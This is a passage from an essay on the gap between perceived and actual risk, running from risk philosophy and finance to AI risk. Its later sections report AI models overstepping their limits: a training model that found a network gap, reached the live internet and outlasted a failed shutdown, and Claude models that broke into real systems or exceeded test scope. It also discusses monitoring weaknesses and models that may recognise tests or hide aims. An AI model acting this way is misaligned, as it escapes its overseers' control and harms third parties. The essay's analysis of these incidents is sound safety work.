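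Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, tried to match their groups better. They asked 36 experienced helicopter pilots and 28 trainees, all Turkish men with the same military education, to rate the riskiness of 13 kinds of incident from 0 to 100. The trainees gave significantly higher ratings for five of them. For electrical failures, the trainees' average was 50 and the pilots' was 30. The pilots' ratings also matched the actual frequencies of the incidents better, so expertise does seem to help, at least where pilots receive a detailed report after every accident.

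But this measure of accuracy works only if "riskiness" means frequency. A trainee who rated a rare incident as high-risk because it would probably kill him would have looked inaccurate, even if he knew exactly how rare it was. We have to decide what counts as part of a risk before we can say who judges risks more accurately.

### An eye or a game

Thompson and Dean describe two conceptions of risk. On the probabilist conception, probability is essential to risk, while consent and dread are incidental, like the colour of an eye. Every eye has some colour, and people may have strong feelings about it, but colour doesn't help decide whether something is an eye. On the contextualist conception, probability is just one of the features that can characterise a risk, along with others such as consent and familiarity. Games are similar in that some have opponents and others have time limits or winners,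 but no one feature makes something a game.

These are the ends of a spectrum, and few people hold either extreme. Thompson and Dean place Starr near the probabilist end, because in 1980 he and Chris Whipple recognised only two sources of disagreement about risk, beliefs about probabilities and beliefs about the value of outcomes. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette is a weaker probabilist. She thinks values affect even estimates of probability, for instance when an analyst decides whether to study poor people separately because they are more exposed to toxic substances, but she still puts probability at the centre. Alonzo Plough and Sheldon Krimsky are near the contextualist end. They observe that people sometimes talk about risk to express anxiety about losing control, whether or not they expect any harm. Kunreuther and Slovic also endorse contextualism.

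The grass snake example counts against the strongest form of contextualism. Suppose the walker dreads snakes, has never seen one like this, and never agreed to share the path with it. There is still no risk that the snake will poison her, so some possibility of harm seems essential to risk. A contextualist can accept this and still hold that, once harm is possible, consent and fairness are as much part of the risk as the probability of that harm.

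### Fifty deaths in one aeroplane

Kunreuther and Slovic ask whether the deaths of 50 passengers in separate car accidents are equivalent to the deaths of 50 in one plane crash. Suppose a company is sending its 50 employees to a conference. If they all take one plane, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will crash and kill everyone. If they drive separately, each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on the way. Each employee's chance of death is the same either way, and so is the expected number of deaths, 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005.

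The company faces different risks in the two cases, though. The chance that at least one employee dies is 1 in 10,000 with the plane and about 1 in 200 (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰) with the cars. The chance that all 50 die is 1 in 10,000 with the plane and 0.0001⁵⁰ with the cars, which is a decimal point followed by 199 zeros and a 1. A company that could recover from one death but not from 50 has a good reason to prefer the cars.

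A probabilist can explain this preference using only probabilities and outcomes, as long as she doesn't treat expected deaths as the whole risk and has a view about how much worse it is to lose everyone at once. Hansson counts the idea that people should judge risks by such averages among his myths of risk, and even Starr and Whipple allowed judgements about the value of an outcome. So lay people who rate potentially catastrophic technologies as very risky may be weighing probabilities and harms differently from experts who go by expected deaths.

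### Accepted and imposed risks

Consent is a harder case for the probabilist. Kunreuther and Slovic ask whether a risk imposed on a child is more serious than a known risk that an adult accepts voluntarily. Their example varies age as well as consent, so it is better to compare two adults. Maria has read the taxi company's safety report and volunteered as a test passenger. Tom cycles to work on the same streets, and nobody has asked whether he accepts the risk. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in an accident with one of the taxis this year, and the two deaths would be equally bad.

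Tom has a complaint that Maria doesn't. But suppose the company asks for his consent and he freely gives it. The cars and his route stay the same, so he is just as likely to die. It would be odd for him to say that cycling had become less risky because he had signed a form. This suggests that consent doesn't affect the size of a risk.

People who consent to a risk can often control it too, which can affect its size. A climber can turn back if the weather worsens, but someone living beside a chemical plant can't shut it down. People who rate involuntary risks as higher may be responding partly to a real difference in probability.

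A contextualist could reply that she never said Tom's signature would change his chance of dying. "Risk" is also a verb for something people do. Once Tom has agreed, he can no longer say that the company is risking his life without asking him, although the probability is the same. Thompson and Dean imagine a group of people who think of risks as intentional actions, different from familiar hazards and freak accidents. If these people ask an agency about a risk and it sends them a probability, they may feel misled, and the agency may conclude that they are irrational.

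Thompson and Dean add that in some legal settings the question of consent comes first. If someone voluntarily took on a risk, a court may not need to know the probability of harm at all, and if someone else forced it on them, the probability may be largely irrelevant. But consent can matter to a court without being part of the risk, just as an owner's agreement to lend her bicycle determines whether someone borrowed or stole it without being part of the bicycle.

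### Dread and fairness

Dread doesn't seem to affect the size of a risk either. A nervous passenger who takes a sedative before a flight will dread it less, but the plane is no safer. Dread can still be a sign that an analyst has left something out. Kunreuther and Slovic ask whether a risk of cancer, which people dread, is worse than a risk of a car accident. Someone who says yes may think a slow and painful death is worse than a sudden one, which is a judgement about severity.

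Fairness depends on who bears a risk and who benefits. Suppose a factory can release its fumes through a tall chimney, giving each of 10,000 people a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, or through a low one, giving each of 100 people a 1 in 100 chance. The expected toll is one death either way, but each person exposed to the low chimney's fumes faces 100 times the risk. An analyst can report this difference as a fact about probabilities, but whether it is unfair depends partly on other facts, such as who profits from the factory and what other burdens the 100 people bear. Hansson also rejects as a myth the idea that decisions should weigh total risks against total benefits. Comparing totals would not reveal the difference between the chimneys, even if every probability were correct.

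### Size and acceptability

The probabilist can distinguish the size of a risk from its acceptability. Its size depends on how likely the harms are and how bad they would be. Whether it is acceptable also depends on consent, fairness, the benefits and the alternatives. A dying patient may reasonably accept an operation that has a one-in-three chance of killing her. But it is unacceptable for a man to point a gun with a million chambers and one bullet at a sleeping stranger and pull the trigger for fun, even though the risk is tiny.

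If the contextualist is right, experts and the public disagree partly because they are judging different things. Kunreuther and Slovic think many conflicts over risk may arise this way, which would explain why reciting statistics often does little to change people's attitudes. No crash record could resolve that part of the disagreement. The probabilist can agree, but she will say the residents are disputing whether the risk is acceptable, not how large it is.

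This makes the dispute look like one about the meaning of a word, though Thompson and Dean think it is more than that. They compare it to disputes about justice, which people can't settle by agreeing on a definition. But a probabilist can take into account anything that consent or fairness could add to a decision, by treating it as part of whether the risk is acceptable. For example, only 6 hazardous-waste facilities were built in the United States in the 1980s out of 81 applications, and communities resisted them however small the experts said the risks were. Kunreuther and Slovic recommend giving communities the power to negotiate terms or refuse. A probabilist could support the same policy, because whether a community agrees helps determine whether the risk is acceptable.

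The choice of words can still affect decisions when a law or an institution uses "risk" to decide what counts. In the 1990s, members of the US Congress proposed requiring agencies to justify major new regulations with extensive risk assessments based only on the best available scientific data. If a regulator may act only against large risks, and the size of a risk doesn't include consent or fairness, the regulator may never consider them, even though most probabilists would say they matter. Residents can also lose out if they have no say until the assessment is finished. By then, someone else has decided which harms to measure, and may have included cyclists in an average for all road users instead of measuring their risk separately.

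Using "risk" for everything has a drawback too. A resident may rate the taxis as extremely risky because nobody asked for her consent, because she thinks they will kill five people a year, or for both reasons. The council can't tell which from her rating, so it might respect her view as a difference in values when she is really mistaken about the number of deaths. It therefore seems better to keep the size of a risk separate from its acceptability, as long as nobody assumes that a small risk must be acceptable.

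The council could find out by asking her whether she would still object if she believed the company's figures. If she says no, better evidence about crashes could change her mind. If she says yes, the company will have to offer her something else, such as a say in which streets the taxis may use.

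## How the perception of a risk changes the risk

What someone thinks about a risk can change it. A resident who is afraid of the driverless taxis may cycle to work by a longer route to avoid them, which lowers her chance of being hit by one. Her neighbour, who has heard that the cars always stop, may step out in front of one. Adams saw this effect as a problem for anyone who tries to measure "actual" risk. People measure risks in order to decide how to behave, he wrote, and their behaviour then changes what they have just measured. He compared this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which he summarised as the idea that measuring a particle's position alters it unpredictably.

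### Causing a risk and being part of it

If a man weighs himself, dislikes the result and eats less for a month, his belief about his weight has changed his weight. The dependence is causal, and his weight is still not a matter of opinion. A song's popularity depends on people's attitudes constitutively, which means that it consists in people liking the song. If everyone stopped liking the song tonight, it would be unpopular at once, with no further step needed.

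Actual and perceived risk would be inseparable only if the perception were part of the risk itself. If the resident's fear merely causes her to change her route, her fear and her chance of being hit are still separate, and one can change without the other. For example, she might become terrified but take the same route as before. But if her fear were part of the risk, as contextualists think dread can be, nobody could fully describe the risk without mentioning her fear.

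Adams's argument is about how the perception of a risk causally affects the risk. It shows that a measurement of risk can go out of date, perhaps because someone published it, but not that there was nothing to measure. The practical difficulty is still serious, because an analyst predicting a risk may also have to predict how people will react to her prediction.

### Drivers and pedestrians

Adams says that everyone manages risk when they can see the danger for themselves. People duck when something is about to hit them, without working out the probability. He thinks this is why safety measures so often disappoint. When anti-lock brakes were introduced, some insurers expected fewer accidents and gave discounts to drivers who had them. By 1997 they were withdrawing the discounts. Accident claims suggested that drivers with the new brakes drove more recklessly because they felt safer.

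Claims records can't show what drivers felt, and reckless drivers may have been keener to buy the brakes. Drivers could also offset only part of the extra safety by taking more risks. But it is plausible that people adjust their behavior to the risk they perceive, and this applies to pedestrians too. A road can be so obviously dangerous that parents never let their children cross it, so few children are injured there. A planner who looked only at the accident figures might think the road was safe.

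Adams made a related complaint that proposals for a "Richter scale" of risk assumed past accident statistics were a good measure of future risk. The taxi company's spokesman makes the same assumption. If cyclists in other cities kept away from the taxis out of fear, their caution helped keep his injury figures low. If he persuades the residents that the taxis are safe, they may become less careful, and the injury rate may rise above the one he quoted.

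None of this applies to dangers that people don't know about, such as the arsenic in the medieval villagers' well.

### How a boom makes a crash worse

The frightened cyclist makes herself safer. In financial markets, a low estimate of risk can increase the danger. Danielsson (2022), in *Perceived and actual risk*, argues that the two usually move in opposite directions. By "perceived risk" he means the output of a forecasting model, so it is really an assessed risk. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, explain how borrowing connects the estimate to the danger:

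1. During a boom, prices rise steadily. Many models estimate risk from how sharply prices have moved recently, so their estimates fall.
2. Banks must keep their "value at risk", roughly the loss a model predicts for an unusually bad day, no higher than their own capital. When the estimate falls, the same capital allows them to hold more assets.
3. The banks borrow money and buy more. Their purchases push prices up and dampen the fluctuations, which keeps the estimates low.
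4. The banks now have large debts, so even a modest fall in prices would wipe out much of their capital.
5. Bad news arrives and prices fall. The banks lose capital just as the models' estimates jump, so they have to sell. Their sales lower prices further and force another round of selling.

The table uses invented figures to show how a 4% fall in prices affects one bank. The fall comes before the boom in the first column and near the end of the boom in the second. To keep the comparison simple, the bank has £10 million of its own capital in both cases.

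| | Before the boom | Late in the boom |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate of the loss on a bad day | 10% | 5% |
| Assets the bank may hold | £100m | £200m |
| Amount borrowed | £90m | £190m |
| Assets after prices fall by 4% | £96m | £192m |
| Capital left | £6m | £2m |
| Assets it may hold if the estimate is now 10% | £60m | £20m |
| Assets it must sell | £36m | £172m |

The model's estimate halved during the boom, and the same fall in prices now forces the bank to sell almost five times as much. Other banks are likely to be selling at the same time. Danielsson and colleagues compare this to the wobbling of London's Millennium Bridge. When the bridge swayed slightly, pedestrians adjusted their stance, which pushed it further the same way, and soon they were moving in step without meaning to. The banks in the economists' mathematical model don't mind risk and sell only because of the limits,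 so this kind of selling doesn't require panic.

The traders in that model have correct beliefs about how much prices will fluctuate. *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, by Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, describes the risk in such a market as a "fixed point", meaning that when traders expect a certain level of risk, their trading produces exactly that level. It may therefore seem that perceived risk could never be wrong there.

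There are two risks, day-to-day price swings and rare extreme events. When banks have plenty of capital, their trading makes the swings smaller but the extreme events larger. A model can therefore be accurate about tomorrow's prices but unreliable about the next crash. Danielsson accepts that whether this error matters depends on how far ahead someone is looking. His graph of perceived and actual risk shows an imaginary bubble, and he doesn't measure the actual risk in it separately. Still, a regulator who treats calm markets as evidence that a crash is unlikely will relax at the wrong time.

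### Warnings that defeat themselves

Suppose the taxi company's engineer thinks the next software update has a 20% chance of causing a serious crash in its first month if the cars drive as usual, and a 5% chance if the company keeps them below 20 miles an hour. She warns the managers and thinks there is a 60% chance that they will listen. Her overall probability of a crash is then

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 3% + 8% = 11%.

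If someone asks her how likely a crash is, she could honestly answer 20%, 5% or 11%, depending on what the question assumes about the managers.

Suppose they listen, and the month passes without a crash. Because the cars were driving slowly, the month is evidence about her 5% but very little evidence about her 20%, though someone will probably say that she exaggerated. Even if the managers had ignored her, a month without a crash would have been four times as likely as a month with one. To check the 20%, the company would need many similar warnings that managers ignored. If the estimate was right, about a fifth of them should have been followed by a crash. Those cases could be misleading, since managers may be more likely to ignore the weaker warnings.

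She can't solve the problem by announcing only the 11%. The managers might find that figure less alarming than 20% and be less likely to act. If the chance that they slow the cars down fell to 30%, the probability of a crash would be 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 20% = 15.5%, so announcing 11% would have made that estimate too low.

In some cases no single figure would be right. Suppose the managers slow the cars down if, and only if, she announces 10% or more. If she announces 20%, the probability falls to 5%, and if she announces 5%, it stays at 20%. Unlike the financial model, this example has no fixed point. She can still tell them that the probability is 20% at normal speed and 5% below 20 miles an hour, and both statements remain correct whatever they decide.

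A forecaster should therefore say what response she is assuming. This applies to p(doom) too, since two people who agree about the technology may give different figures because only one of them expects governments to act on warnings. Warnings can also bring about the harm they predict. If a newspaper reports that a sound bank may run out of money, the bank's customers may all try to withdraw their savings, and it may then run out.

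### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training a research model on a task that involved searching for information. The model was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI had a safety case for this work, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk was acceptable. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert.

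OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company used the time to investigate the cause and add blocks at two independent layers. OpenAI described its new precautions on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), it now trains these models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break out. OpenAI did not claim that a breach was impossible.

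The gap existed before anyone at OpenAI knew about it, so this is another case of an unknown risk. Its discovery gave people good reason to worry more, but this particular danger probably fell because the company took the discovery seriously. Perceived risk could therefore rise while actual risk was falling, as in a market after a crash. OpenAI's earlier confidence resembles the bank's, since in both cases a reassuring assessment allowed a dangerous activity to go ahead. But the bank's low estimate helped to create the danger, whereas nothing suggests that OpenAI's safety case created the gap.

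If no model escapes in the same way over the next year, that won't show that the alarm in September was exaggerated, because the new blocks will have been in place. Nor will it show that the halt prevented a disaster. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. Anyone who forecasts how much harm its models will do should therefore say whether the forecast assumes further pauses.

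In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues for requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by trial and error. Under such a rule, the assessed risk would affect the actual risk, because an estimate that was too low could let a dangerous run continue. Better safeguards could also have the effect Adams attributed to better brakes. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI believes that stronger evidence requirements give it more confidence to proceed. That confidence may be justified, but if it leads the company to train more dangerous models, some of the added safety will be lost.

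### Fear as a harm

Fear also does harm directly. A resident who lies awake worrying about the taxis is worse off even if no taxi comes near her. Perception is part of this harm itself, because there can be no fear without someone who is afraid. But her fear is a separate harm from a crash, and other people can be wrong about how common such fear is. The spokesman may think 100 residents are losing sleep over the taxis when 5,000 are.

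The economist Johansson-Stenman asks how governments should treat such fears in *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?* He accepts that people's perceptions of risk are often biased, and he assumes that policy should aim at people's expected welfare rather than at satisfying their preferences, which he admits is sometimes paternalistic. He argues that even mistaken fears matter to policy, because welfare depends on both objective and subjective risks. Subjective risks affect welfare because fear is a form of suffering and because people choose between risky options according to what they believe. For example, someone who overestimates the danger of the taxis may drive herself home when she is too tired to drive safely.

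Suppose the council can afford only one of two improvements. A better sensor would prevent two injuries a year, but nobody would notice it. A light that shows pedestrians when a car has detected them would prevent no injuries but would stop 5,000 people worrying. The council would see no value in the light if it counted only objective risk, or in the sensor if it counted only subjective risk. On Johansson-Stenman's view it should count both, which means deciding how much worry is as bad as an injury. It should also ask whether pedestrians would become careless once they had seen the light. If the cars' software is too new to have a safety record, the council will have to use the best assessed risk in place of an objective one.

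One objection is that this rewards people who spread fear, since a campaign group could win public money for its cause by frightening the residents. The residents' distress would still be real, but correcting a false belief may be a cheaper way to relieve it than buying equipment. Johansson-Stenman's analysis includes this option, and assumes that information costs money and can reduce bias. But accurate information doesn't always reduce fear. The neighbour who thinks the taxis always stop may worry more after reading the crash records, and be safer as a result.

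## Which AI risks can be checked, from road crashes to human extinction

If the taxi company predicts ten injuries next year and there are forty, everybody will see that its estimate was too low. A bad estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity could go uncorrected for decades, and if humanity did die out, nobody would be left to correct it. Evidence can partly correct estimates of the risks in between, such as the risk that an AI company's models will do serious damage against the company's wishes.

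### Crashes of driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In an analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, the company found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. The analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026.

What counts as "comparable" is a judgment about drivers, roads and crashes. Human drivers include cautious people, drunk people and teenagers, so a resident who drives well may want to know how the taxis compare with her own driving, just as Evans compared flying with driving by a sober 40-year-old. Roads matter too, because a busy city street has more crashes per mile than an empty motorway. So does the definition of an injury crash, which could cover anything from a bruise to a broken spine, and could include or leave out crashes the other driver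 caused.

These choices can change the figure, but only a very large change would reverse the result. If careful, sober drivers had only half as many injury crashes as the drivers in Waymo's comparison, the taxis would still have 18 crashes for every 50 of theirs, or 64% fewer. For the advantage to disappear, the human figure of 100 would have to be more than five times too high (100 ÷ 18 ≈ 5.6).

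The same mileage is much less informative about deaths. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so about three would be normal over the distance Waymo's cars covered. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would, by luck, have no more than one death about 20% of the time, and a fleet half as deadly would have three or more about 19% of the time. Telling the two fleets apart with any confidence would take several times as many miles.

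A spokesman who talks about the actual risk of ordinary injuries on familiar streets is therefore not exaggerating much. The injury rate exists whatever anyone thinks of it, he knows it roughly, and anyone who disagrees with his choice of drivers or roads can choose others and count again. He knows the rate less well when the software changes so much that nobody is sure the data from earlier miles still apply.

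### Catastrophes caused by misaligned models

An AI model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users didn't intend. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes assessments of the risk that misalignment could lead to a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) rated this risk "low" as of mid-July, up from "very low" in February. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising the rating.

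Claude has never caused a catastrophe, so Anthropic has to support its rating with arguments rather than a count of past cases. One of its eight main claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this second claim with four lines of evidence, which come from its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Its strongest claim for any one of these is that it makes such misalignment "unlikely", and for two of them it claims only "somewhat unlikely".

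Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3) that a model has hidden aims. Each of the four lines of evidence is three times as likely to look reassuring if the model has no such aims than if it does. If the four are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 243 (3 × 3⁴), or about 0.4%. If they would all be misleading together, they count as one piece of evidence, and the odds fall only to 1 to 9, or 10%. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, several of its reassuring results could be wrong for the same reason.

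Anthropic's knowledge of its own models changed considerably during 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the tests had been set up wrongly. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them on 30 July. It found the fourth in August, in transcripts the first search had missed, while collecting material for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

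The fourth incident happened in January, so when Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February, one of its models had already broken into a real system, and the company didn't know. Finding out changed what the company knew, and therefore which estimate was reasonable, but it didn't change what the model had done or was disposed to do. The Risk Report disclosed another gap of this kind, which lasted eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone who had assumed that the filters covered all of Claude's conversations would have overestimated this protection.

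Evidence can sharply correct some estimates of misalignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses 43 test runs in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked a model called Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine runs (21%), it went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were a fair sample of such tests, the long-run share is probably between 11% and 35%, so an estimate of one in a thousand would be far too low.

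But this share applies to security tests with the safeguards off. The larger search covered 481 million transcripts, most of them unrelated to such tests, and found four incidents. A customer can't use either figure to work out how likely Claude is to misbehave while sorting out her accounts, and neither is the probability of a catastrophe.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

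Two people can therefore both rate the risk as "low" and expect different things to happen next. If current models are safe because they have no harmful goals, more capable models may be safe too, but if current models are safe because they can't do enough damage, the rating could be out of date when the next model is released.

Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A member of the public could therefore have reasoned correctly from the published report and still overrated the monitoring. The review also had limits, since the reviewers worked only from the internal report and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

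Outsiders have the same difficulty with the risk that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even the evaluators who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several ways.

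A one-word rating leaves all this out. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller way to report such a judgement. An evaluator who isn't sure how often a model gives false information could say "between 25% and 50%", and then say whether the knowledge behind this range is strong, moderate or weak. The paper adds that weak knowledge doesn't mean poor work, since a careful assessment with little data can be better than an opaque one with a lot. Anthropic may have done its work carefully, but its knowledge of whether a model is hiding its aims seems weak, as does everyone else's.

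### Numbers for human extinction

People who worry about AI often ask each other for their p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of the practice, puts the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky at roughly 95–100%, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at around 10–20% and the investor Marc Andreessen at 0%. Some of this disagreement may be only apparent, because people may have different periods in mind, such as the next 20 years or all future time, or may differ on whether a ruined world with a few thousand survivors counts as doom.

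The Forecasting Research Institute removed much of this vagueness in a 2022 tournament by asking every participant how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median answer was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The other main group, "superforecasters" with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars, gave a median of 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, and few changed their minds.

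Those answers predate ChatGPT, so they are dated. More recent surveys give higher figures, but they are hard to compare with the tournament. The Cosmos Institute gives a mean of about 14% among surveyed AI researchers, but a few very high answers can raise a mean substantially. If nine researchers say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. In a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, about 40% of researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%, but a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

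### Three ways to justify a number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to similar past cases, to a theory that implies the number, or to her record of good forecasts. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

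A risk isn't hard to check just because it involves extinction. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, and they can work out from these how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture around the world. They can combine these results into a probability, and a sceptic can check each step.

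The reference classes people have tried for AI are the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory is also poorly developed. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates rest on shaky assumptions, and even a perfect one wouldn't show whether people would stay in control of the AI.

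There is more evidence about loss of control now than when they wrote, including the break-ins of 2026. Nobody can extrapolate from these incidents to a catastrophe as they can from the small asteroids, because physics connects the size of an asteroid to the damage it does, and there is no known comparable law that connects a model's break-in during a test to the end of humanity. The incidents should still move people's credences, because they show that a model can break into real systems without its developer noticing for months, which someone might have doubted. But it's unclear from the incidents how much anyone should raise their p(doom).

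Narayanan and Kapoor think a superforecaster's record is no reason to believe the probability she gives for extinction, because her skill was never tested on anything similar. They compare her to someone who is very good at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

### How many forecasts would expose a bad forecaster

They also argue mathematically that even a long record would not help, because scoring methods are too insensitive to catch someone who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G (here Fiona and Greg), who both know the true probability of every event. Fiona always states it, but Greg never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would each have to make for Fiona to have a 95% chance of the better score?

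Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it would take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

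Their footnote gives the reasoning, and it is possible to redo it with exact values. Fiona and Greg differ only on the 1% of events with a true probability below 0.01. Averaged over all events, her advantage is about 0.000025 per forecast on the logarithmic score and 0.00000033 on the Brier score. Luck makes each person's score vary far more than that, with a variance of 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score. If *d* is the advantage and *V* the variance, the number of forecasts that each must make is

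1.645² × 2*V* ÷ *d*²,

where 1.645 comes from the 95% requirement, and the 2 is there because both of them are subject to luck. This gives about 2.1 billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and 1.9 trillion for the Brier score. The footnote's figures are lower because it works only with powers of 1%. For the logarithmic score, for instance, it leaves out a factor of 1/4 in Fiona's advantage, and squaring that alone makes a sixteenfold difference.

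But all these figures are for the case where Fiona and Greg answer *different* questions, so luck in which questions each of them gets outweighs a small difference in ability. If they answer the same questions, their forecasts and scores are identical 99% of the time, so most of the luck cancels out.

| Forecasts needed from each | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
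| Recalculated, different questions | 2.1 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Recalculated, same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |

The figures in the last row are a little too low. Among 100,000 questions, only about 1,000 concern events with a probability below 1%, and only about five of those events will happen, which is too few for the usual bell-curve approximation to be accurate. Correcting for this raises the figures to roughly 140,000 and 100,000 questions, which is still about ten million times fewer than a trillion.

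An organiser could catch Greg much more easily by asking only about rare events. If every true probability were below 1%, between 1,000 and 1,400 shared questions would be enough. If they were all around one in a million, about 300 would be enough, because 300 events that each had a 1% chance would all fail to happen only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Much smaller probabilities are harder to test. Showing that a risk was below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases in which the event didn't happen.

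So people can detect exaggerated tail risks in fields with many rare events to ask about, such as aviation or insurance, but not for extinction caused by AI, because nobody has even 300 questions that resemble it. This is the missing reference class problem again, and the scoring argument adds little to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push forecasters towards high numbers. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives a probability of 0 to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. And a forecaster who is unsure of the probability does best by reporting the mean of her range, although they suggest that the median might better capture what she believes. Suppose she thinks the chance of extinction is equally likely to be one in a million, 0.1% or 10%. Her median is 0.1%, but her mean is about 3.4%. But the mean is her overall credence that the event will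 happen, as it was for the analyst who feared a small chance of mass illness among divers, so reporting it isn't a distortion.

Selection is a more convincing reason to expect high estimates. People who think AI could end the world are more likely to work on AI safety, where most of their colleagues agree with them. Someone who samples that community will get high estimates even if nobody in it reasons badly.

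### Whether p(doom) can be wrong

The Cosmos Institute goes further, arguing that a p(doom) describes only the speaker's state of mind. If so, no outside fact could show the number to be wrong, and the essay concludes that other people learn from it only how worried the speaker is. The essay contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the parish records would have shown that he was wrong. According to the essay, no outcome would show that someone with a p(doom) of 30% was mistaken.

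No single outcome would show whether a probability of extinction was right, but the same is true of a 30% chance of rain. An outcome can still be strong or weak evidence against a forecast. Suppose that humanity is alive and well in 2101. That would have been about 20 times as likely under the superforecasters' 0.38% as under a p(doom) of 95% (0.9962 ÷ 0.05), so it would be strong evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts. But it would have been only about 1.03 times as likely under 0.38% as under the experts' 3% (0.9962 ÷ 0.97), so it would do almost nothing to settle the disagreement between the tournament's two main groups.

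The Cosmos Institute also wavers on whether a p(doom) can be right or wrong. It says that a researcher's estimate could match "whatever the actual risk turns out to be", but only by luck. If there is an actual risk, an estimate that doesn't match it is wrong, even if nobody can ever prove it. The essay's better objection is that nobody can correct the estimate. A forecaster can replace one story about how AI might kill everyone with another, raise her estimate from 5% to 7.5%, and never encounter evidence that forces her to lower it.

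### Why experts disagree

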